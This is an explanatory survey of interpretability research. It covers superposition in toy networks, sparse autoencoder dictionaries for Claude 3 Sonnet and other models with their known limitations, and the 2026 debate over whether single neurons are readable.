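In high-dimensional spaces, even two randomly chosen directions barely overlap. If we turn the axes of an m-dimensional space so that one lies along the first direction, the overlap is a single coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average, and a typical overlap is about 1/√m. This is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.016 in 4,000.

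Large overlaps also become extremely unlikely. In m dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε, in either sign, is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is no larger than e^(mε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below one. Some set of N directions must therefore have no such pair. With ε = 0.1, 4,000 dimensions can hold at least about 22,000 directions that are all within six degrees of right angles to one another. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to about 485 million.

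Even when the directions fit, a network may be unable to read them, because the interference from active features adds up. If 40 other features are fully active in 4,000 dimensions and their overlaps are random, the error in a reading is typically about √(40/4,000), or 0.1. In the worst case, the overlaps all shift the reading in the same direction. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues (2026) about reading every possible combination of k active features with one fixed linear map. The number of dimensions this requires grows almost as fast as k², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A method that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the hidden vector needs a number of dimensions only roughly proportional to k. Such methods come from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and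 they require much more computation than a single layer of a network performs. The number of concepts a layer can use therefore depends heavily on how many are active at once.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Superposition would explain such neurons, because a network that stores more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for more than one feature. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network with ten features to store and a ReLU on each of its five hidden neurons. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature and the network did not store the rest. When each feature was active at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

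Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them does not show that a network uses it. In the earlier example, both neurons mixed "Italian" and "old", yet the two features had directions at right angles and there were enough dimensions for both. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, which must overlap. A single decoder must also be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

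Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features, and either noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations then kept them together. In other cases, a neuron may seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept it represents. For example, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond both to heating a gas and to mixing two gases, which could seem unrelated to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

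Apparent coherence is unreliable as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a trained model and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for its neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

### Storing and computing

The toy networks described so far only reproduce their inputs, but a useful network must also compute new features from old ones. To test whether networks can do this in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained some to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs ranging from −1 to 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features, but the researchers gave them 100. As the features became rarer, each neuron tended to help compute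 more of them. When each feature was active once in 1,000 inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

They traced one way these networks limit the interference. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then adds half of its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, the activation is 0.5, so the second output correctly gets 1, but the first gets an unwanted 0.25. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the activation is 2, so the first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets an unwanted 4. Another neuron, active when x₁ is positive, subtracts more than 4 from the second output, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

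Computing with features generally takes more dimensions than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the two for tasks in which each output is the AND of two yes/no inputs, so it is active only when both inputs are. If the number of simultaneously active features is fixed, storing d features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d. But a network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of d ANDs needs about d log d bits in its weights to specify the list, and a layer of width m has only m² weights. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, the number of ANDs can therefore grow no faster than m²/log m, while the number of stored features can grow exponentially with m. This limit is for networks that must handle any list, and a particular list may need fewer neurons.

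One such exception is computing the AND of every pair of inputs at once, since no list of pairs has to be specified. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that for d inputs, the number of neurons needs to grow only as the eighth power of log d. For a million inputs, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the theorem describes growth at very large d and doesn't provide a practical design. They also showed that all the pairwise ANDs can be read from the activations of suitable networks with random weights. Finding an AND with a probe in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

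Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether training finds such solutions. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, and they took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the target output accidentally mixed the features together. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

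Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. When trained on squared error, the network still handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes the large errors on dropped features much more heavily, the network handled all of them. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving the first feature's activation pattern onto the second feature's neurons changed the output to the second feature, so the network did use these patterns. However, its outputs were too weak, at about 81% of the correct slope. Whether features shared neurons depended on how the researchers scored errors as well as on how rare the features were.

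### Width and prediction error

As language models get larger, their prediction error falls as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is part of the reason. They used almost the same toy network, but gave the features different frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition by shrinking the weights or pushing each direction towards length 1. With little superposition, the network kept the most frequent features and its error came from the rest, so how quickly the error fell with width depended on how common those remaining features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the error came mainly from overlaps between their directions. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved the error for a wide range of feature frequencies.

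Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the final layer, which turns the residual stream into predictions. The squared overlaps between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The models' error, excluding the part that no increase in size removes, fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

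The match with the toy network is close, but other causes could produce a similar exponent. Wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the error depends on depth. Treating tokens as features also makes overlap unavoidable, since more than 50,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis did not measure the middle layers, where a model would hold most of the concepts that could explain its behaviour.

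### Circles and curves

The toy networks assume that each feature is a single direction and that features occur independently. Some concepts fit the first assumption badly. For example, a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of the week. A circle would put them next to each other, but it needs two dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from trained language models that some quantities vary along curves (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) and that some concepts span several dimensions (Engels and colleagues, 2025). These findings don't show how common such features are.

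Correlations may explain some of these shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always occur together, the networks tended to put them at right angles. If there wasn't enough room, the two directions moved side by side, and with even less room, they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on correlated features can arrange them in clusters and cycles that resemble structures in language models. Overlap is then partly useful, because related features help to reconstruct one another. The number of features is also ambiguous, since the seven days of the week on a circle could be seven overlapping features in two dimensions, or one two-dimensional feature with no superposition.

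### From toy networks to trained models

The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition in small networks when features are rare and a nonlinear step can filter out interference. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research independently reproduced several of the main results. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to carry over to larger models, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. To support their expectation, they noted that the image model InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which respond to rarer and more specific things, such as floppy ears rather than edges.

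This evidence is indirect. Researchers know the features in a toy network and can count them, but they have to estimate those in a language model, usually with tools such as sparse autoencoders that assume features are sparse and lie along fixed directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in one of Anthropic's Claude models, says the toy networks show only that superposition occurs in some situations.

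There is some direct evidence for one of the assumptions, that the activations for different concepts add up. Besides the pink-elephant result, Klindt and colleagues found that an image model's activations for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat added up to roughly its activation for a photograph of both. But this is "superposition" in an older sense, which doesn't require more features than dimensions.

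The hypothesis also predicts that an attacker could cause mistakes by changing many overlapping features slightly, so that their interference adds up on one target. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded in small classifiers with one dimension for every class. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether superposition is a necessary or common cause of this vulnerability in ordinary deep networks. They also found no direct test of another prediction by Elhage and colleagues, that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each input, should have less superposition.

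If trained models do use superposition, it will complicate causal explanations even when researchers have found the right features. In the pentagon, the weights connect A to B with a strength of 0.309, although A and B are unrelated. The bias cancels this connection when A is active alone, but someone drawing a causal diagram from the weights would include an arrow from A to B. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such connections as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single outputs to a general account of how a model works.

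## Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers usually estimate the features of a trained language model with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The literature usually calls the dictionary's entries "features", a term that, unlike "entry", implies that the model itself uses them.

### Encoder, code and decoder

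The best-known example is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. An activation x is a vector of D numbers, and the dictionary has F entries, where F is much larger than D. The encoder computes one number for each entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, eᵢ · x is the weighted sum of x, and cᵢ is a learned constant. Most of the results are zero, and the F numbers together are the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each entry's number by that entry's learned direction dᵢ and adds everything up, along with a constant vector b:

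x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many designs prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

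Researchers hope that when only a few entries are active, each will correspond to something people can name, but the formula has no term for meaning.

A higher λ gives a shorter list and a worse reconstruction. Suppose an activation contains a single entry with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. The total to minimise is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best code has f = 0.9, and it would omit the entry if its true strength were 0.1 or less. Many later designs avoid this shrinkage with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

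The penalty can also favour the wrong causes. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, A and C at full strength add up to the same vector as B at 0.618. Even if the autoencoder's dictionary contains all five true directions, the penalty is 2λ for using A and C and only 0.618λ for using B. Both codes reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours B.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

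Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since replaced. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

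The researchers looked at the texts that activated an entry most strongly to find out what it responded to. For one entry in the largest dictionary, nearly all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The entry also responded to Japanese, Russian and Greek texts about the bridge, and to photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

The researchers then asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 texts that activated the entry, from 0 if the bridge was irrelevant to 3 if the label cleanly identified the text. Texts that activated the entry strongly got high ratings. Similar bridges and other tourist attractions also activated it, but more weakly.

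The researchers had picked this entry because it was easy to describe. For a fairer test, they drew 100 entries and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the entries than for the neurons. For 82% of a random sample of entries, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so most entries were not simply copies of neurons.

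Labeling an entry "Golden Gate Bridge" implies both that the concept is present when the entry is active (specificity) and that the entry is active whenever the concept is present (sensitivity). The 0-to-3 ratings measure specificity. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity.

### Amplifying an entry

A label based on when an entry is active does not establish what the entry does, so the researchers fixed the bridge entry at ten times its highest natural value while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed an entry for errors in computer code at three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. With the same entry at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced if it had been correct. With an entry for addition at five times its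 maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These interventions show that the directions affect the output as one would expect from their labels. But the bridge experiment used an entry at ten times its maximum, which is far outside normal operation, so it doesn't show how the direction usually affects the output.

Ablation at natural values is better evidence about ordinary behaviour. The researchers gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and had it complete "John feels". The entries for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on whether it preferred "sad" to "happy". Leaving aside some entries that respond to the start of any text, two of the three most active entries affected the answer less. One responded to the "be" in "want to be" and the other to the word "alone".

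### What the dictionaries left out

The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance measures how much an activation changes from one input to another, and small changes can greatly affect the output. The unexplained part, up to 35%, could therefore contain causes that no entry describes.

The largest dictionary also lacked entries for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would get its own entry only in a dictionary with about a billion entries in use. A model can still represent such a concept by combining others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify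 New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought their list was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that completing it with the same method would take much more computing power than training the model took.

Enlarging the dictionary also brings diminishing returns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the small language model GPT-2, doubling the size each time, from 768 entries to 98,304. The first doubling reduced the squared error by 18% and the last by 6%.

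### Splitting, combining and absorption

Larger dictionaries fill gaps in smaller ones, but they also change the existing entries. The smallest Claude dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since "scarlet" and "red" are both real properties, and which one gives the better explanation depends on the outcome being explained. But it means the number of causes someone finds depends on the dictionary they use.

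Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting their entries into smaller ones. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary, such as one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Entries that resembled existing ones tended to make it worse because they counted the same information twice. Some resembled several existing entries and seemed to combine them.

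The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along directions at right angles, each at strength 1. Using a separate dictionary entry for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" entry of length 1 would reconstruct the same vector at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine combined entries gets a lower penalty by using them than by using one entry for each of the six properties the model represents.

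Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training another autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

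Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no dictionary size is likely to produce such a set, although they tested only two fairly small models and no dictionary as large as Claude's. They still consider dictionaries useful and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

Absorption causes more trouble for labels. Suppose one entry represents words that start with L and another represents the word "lion". The code becomes shorter if the lion entry's direction also includes "starts with L", because the general entry can then stay inactive. The general entry would still be labeled "starts with L", but it would not activate for "lion" or any other word whose own entry had absorbed the letter. Someone reading the list of active entries would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented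 the first letter of "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, and found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. Shorter lists are easier for people to use, but training dictionaries to produce them makes general labels less reliable.

### Different seeds

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the entries it learns are the model's own factors, changing the seed should change them little. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and codes, apart from their order and sign.

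Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They paired the entries of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions overlapped by at least 0.7. The share was 42% for the small model Pythia 160M and 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had accurate labels, including one for abbreviated place names and institutions in legal citations, so a single run misses features that people could name.

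How much the learned features overlap between training runs depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose used TopK for their main results, but found more overlap when they used the older L1 penalty, as Templeton and colleagues had. They also found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and the Claude dictionaries were far larger than any of theirs.

A later study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, gives a partial defence. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, although they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions practically never overlap by 0.7, so an entry that reappears across runs must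 reflect something in the activations.

Removing the stable entries also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly made up for the unstable entries being active less often. Labels mentioned fragments of words for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones. Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared in other runs, but as a group they covered much the same subspace every time.

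However, agreement between runs cannot rule out a bias they all share. If the penalty is lower for a single "blue square" entry than for separate "blue" and "square" entries, every run may produce the same combined entry, whatever its seed.

### Scores for near-random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how well its labels predict them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bad dictionary could also score well. They gave each entry a random direction and let training turn it only slightly, keeping its overlap with the starting direction at or above 0.8. They compared these "soft-frozen" dictionaries with fully trained ones on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B.

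| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes on single entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers scored the labels using two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy described an entry based on up to 15 texts that strongly activated it. The other used that description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate the entry, and half of them did. For causal editing, the researchers replaced some of one city's entry values with another's and tested whether the model would then place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French.

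The soft-frozen directions are only partly random. An overlap of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, which is large in a space where unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. When they froze the encoder weights instead, so that random patterns determined when each entry was active, only about 30% of labels scored above 0.7. Training therefore helps, but the gaps in the table are small enough that a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own directions, even when the score comes from an intervention.

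The same team also trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. One of them, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. About 20 features were active at once, which causes far more interference in 100 dimensions than in thousands, so the test may be harder than recovering features from a real language model. But when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only three features despite explaining about 67% of the variance. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, but good reconstruction did not show whether an autoencoder had recovered them.

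Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading. Chanin audited six measures in the standard test suite and found that two could get worse as an autoencoder trained. The automated label scores were highly repeatable, but Chanin could not check them against known features because artificial activations come with no text to describe.

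Better tests are possible when people supply the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored how well the entries of image-model dictionaries matched concepts that people had marked in photographs. The scores dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, so they distinguished learned entries from chance. The method can only test for concepts that somebody thought to mark.

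### Probes and prompts

Simpler tools have often worked better than sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer. Wu and colleagues (2025) used the AxBench benchmark to compare ways of detecting concepts in two Gemma models and steering the models' outputs. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, directions computed from labelled examples did well at detection, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built from sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. Their team then gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

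The advantage that some studies report for dictionaries can depend on the classifier they are compared with. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes positive results on Gemma, but the competing classifier used only the activation at the last token. In a separate study, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) added competing classifiers that combined activations from the whole text, and the dictionaries' apparent advantage shrank.

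Defenders reply that a probe requires someone to choose the concept first. Templeton and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for directions that meant "black piece here" or "white piece here", but the network represented whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. A dictionary does not depend on guessing the right variables, but it may still fail to find them. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello network.

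### Can people read directions more easily than neurons?

Researchers test automated labels by checking whether one language model can predict an entry from another's description. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested people instead, using the image classifier ResNet50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two further images shared the visual elements of the strongly activating set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

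The researchers found the directions with matrix factorisation, another way of learning a dictionary, rather than with a sparse autoencoder. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most and expressed the layer's activations as sums of ten directions. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. They recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the attention checks and practice rounds.

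In the first experiment, participants were right 83.5% of the time with directions and 78.8% with neurons. Participants could sometimes succeed without identifying the feature, for example by noticing that only one set showed monkeys. A second experiment therefore made the content of the two sets as similar as possible, and accuracy was 85.1% with directions and 76.2% with neurons. In a third, which added synthetic images designed to show the feature, accuracy was 80.0% and 74.1%. The advantage of directions grew in deeper layers. Ablating a direction also reduced the network's score for its answer more than ablating a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers.

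Colin and colleagues caution that the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, a rough proxy for understanding. People may group images correctly without being able to say what they have in common, and they did not have to predict the classifier's decisions. The researchers also chose the most prominent of ten directions each time, so an average dictionary entry might do worse. The neurons were often readable too, since people identified the right image about three-quarters of the time.

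### More than one valid dictionary

Most of these comparisons measure how close a dictionary comes to the right list of directions, but a deeper objection is that there may be no single right list.

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and that all times are equally common. A dictionary could cover the circle with six directions, 60 degrees apart, centred on midnight, 4 am, 8 am and so on. Turning all six by 30 degrees would move the centres to 2 am, 6 am, 10 am and so on. The average error and the average penalty would stay the same, because the circle looks the same after the turn. Different seeds could produce either dictionary, and people could label the entries of both, but neither set of six times would be a more accurate account of how the model represents time.

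Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable dictionary entries cover the same subspace in each run but divide it differently. This fits the general argument, which they cite from Bhalla and colleagues (2026), that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in artificial data with true individual features. When those features shared a small subspace, the autoencoders found the subspace but not the features. A model with an unstable dictionary may therefore still have definite features that the training method did not single out.

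Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing the activations into categories that can be divided further. On this view, San Francisco can be one entry or eleven, depending on the question. Templeton and colleagues raise a different difficulty. A model may spread a feature across several layers, and a dictionary for one layer would then capture only part of it, however many entries it had.

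The result of the Golden Gate Bridge experiment holds even if there is no single correct dictionary, because pushing the activation along the feature's direction has the same effect however researchers found it. But the choice of dictionary does affect claims about how many concepts a model used for an answer, or which concepts it lacks. For example, a dictionary with no feature for a London borough is poor evidence that the model has no representation of the borough.

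## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Researchers need a learned dictionary only if they cannot read a network's own neurons. Much of the early evidence that they can't came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers took this neuron as a sign of superposition, in which two unrelated things share a neuron because the network has too few neurons to give each its own. If they are right, a list of what activates a neuron is nearly useless, because the network could have paired cats with almost anything else.

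In October 2026, Nick Cammarata withdrew this reading, which he and others had argued for. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks mostly group related things together and that the field misread its most famous examples. He labels the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata had studied InceptionV1 with Chris Olah and now works at the AI company Goodfire. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the essay drew praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among others.

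### Cats, cars and a V shape

Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, "cat" and "car" are both too specific, just as "scarlet" is too specific for the pigeon that pecks at anything red. The claim could be tested by showing the network a V on a blank background, which should activate the neuron, and a cat with the V-shaped part of its face covered, which should not.

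A second example from InceptionV1 had seemed even stronger. Olah and Cammarata found a car feature whose connections spread into a set of dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything in it. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed for an example.

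In the last layer of InceptionV1, however, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with later engineering improvements meant to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

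This seems to contradict the results from toy networks that stored five features in two dimensions, but both could be right. In most of those toy networks, features occurred independently, so there was no broader category to store instead. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always occur together and left very little room, the network merged each pair into one direction, much as Cammarata's smaller networks merged kinds of car. If both results are right, how much superposition a real network has would depend partly on how closely its features are related.

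Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows into neighbouring meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated strings. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too were growing into neighbouring meanings.

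A neuron's history can explain why it responds to two things, but later layers can't use that history to determine which of them is present. This hardly matters if the neuron has the same activation for "diy" and "do it yourself", which mean the same thing. But if it has the same activation for a cat and a car, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them, and an explanation of the network's answer has to include those neurons too.

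Other work on image models is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than those based on principal components. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so it may have similar design faults, which could explain the result. That explanation is less convincing for ResNet50, a later design in which Colin and colleagues found directions somewhat easier for people to read than neurons.

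### Counting a neuron's jobs

Earlier figures for language models were very low. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By contrast, Cammarata's preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

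A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them, after putting the first through a curve called SiLU:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z)

The first sum acts as a gate. If it is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, and multiplying that by a second sum of 2 or −2 gives an activation of 5.7 or −5.7. If the first sum is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the activation stays close to zero whether the second sum is 2 or −2. One neuron can therefore have strong activations of both signs, for different reasons. A neuron that responded to legal texts at one pole and recipes at the other would count as two poles with one job each, so the share of whole neurons with a single job could be well below 90%.

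The figure also depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The auditing tool missed this connection because it looked only at preceding text. Whether these are one job or three is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata says the exact number matters little, and that he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

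The reason things share a neuron matters more, but people are good at finding connections after the fact, even for the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined. A description that merely sounds right is therefore weak evidence. Three studies from 2026 used stricter tests.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons control a language model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". The researchers used four kinds of sentence like this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind, they chose the most influential neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs.

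In the test, they kept the chosen neurons, which they call a circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. Suppose "have" leads "has" by 4 points in the intact model, by 0 when every neuron is at its average, and by 3.8 when only the circuit works normally. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0)/(4 − 0), or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others alone. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the lead.

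About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, counting a neuron separately for each position in the sentence. The model has around 460,000 neurons. Circuits made from the entries of sparse autoencoders were no smaller. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders. One is that researchers had often measured the summed output of a whole block of neurons instead of each neuron's own activation. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations. This is probably because the activation curve acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons preferred axes, while the summed output has no preferred axes. The same explanation may apply to the family-tree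 network.

The other reason was the method of estimating influence. Integrated gradients, the usual method, changes a neuron's activation in small steps and adds up the estimated effects, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which makes a single estimate from a simplified copy of the model with its curves replaced by straight lines. They then tested the selected neurons in the original model. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. The tools were therefore partly responsible for the neurons' poor reputation, as Cammarata argues.

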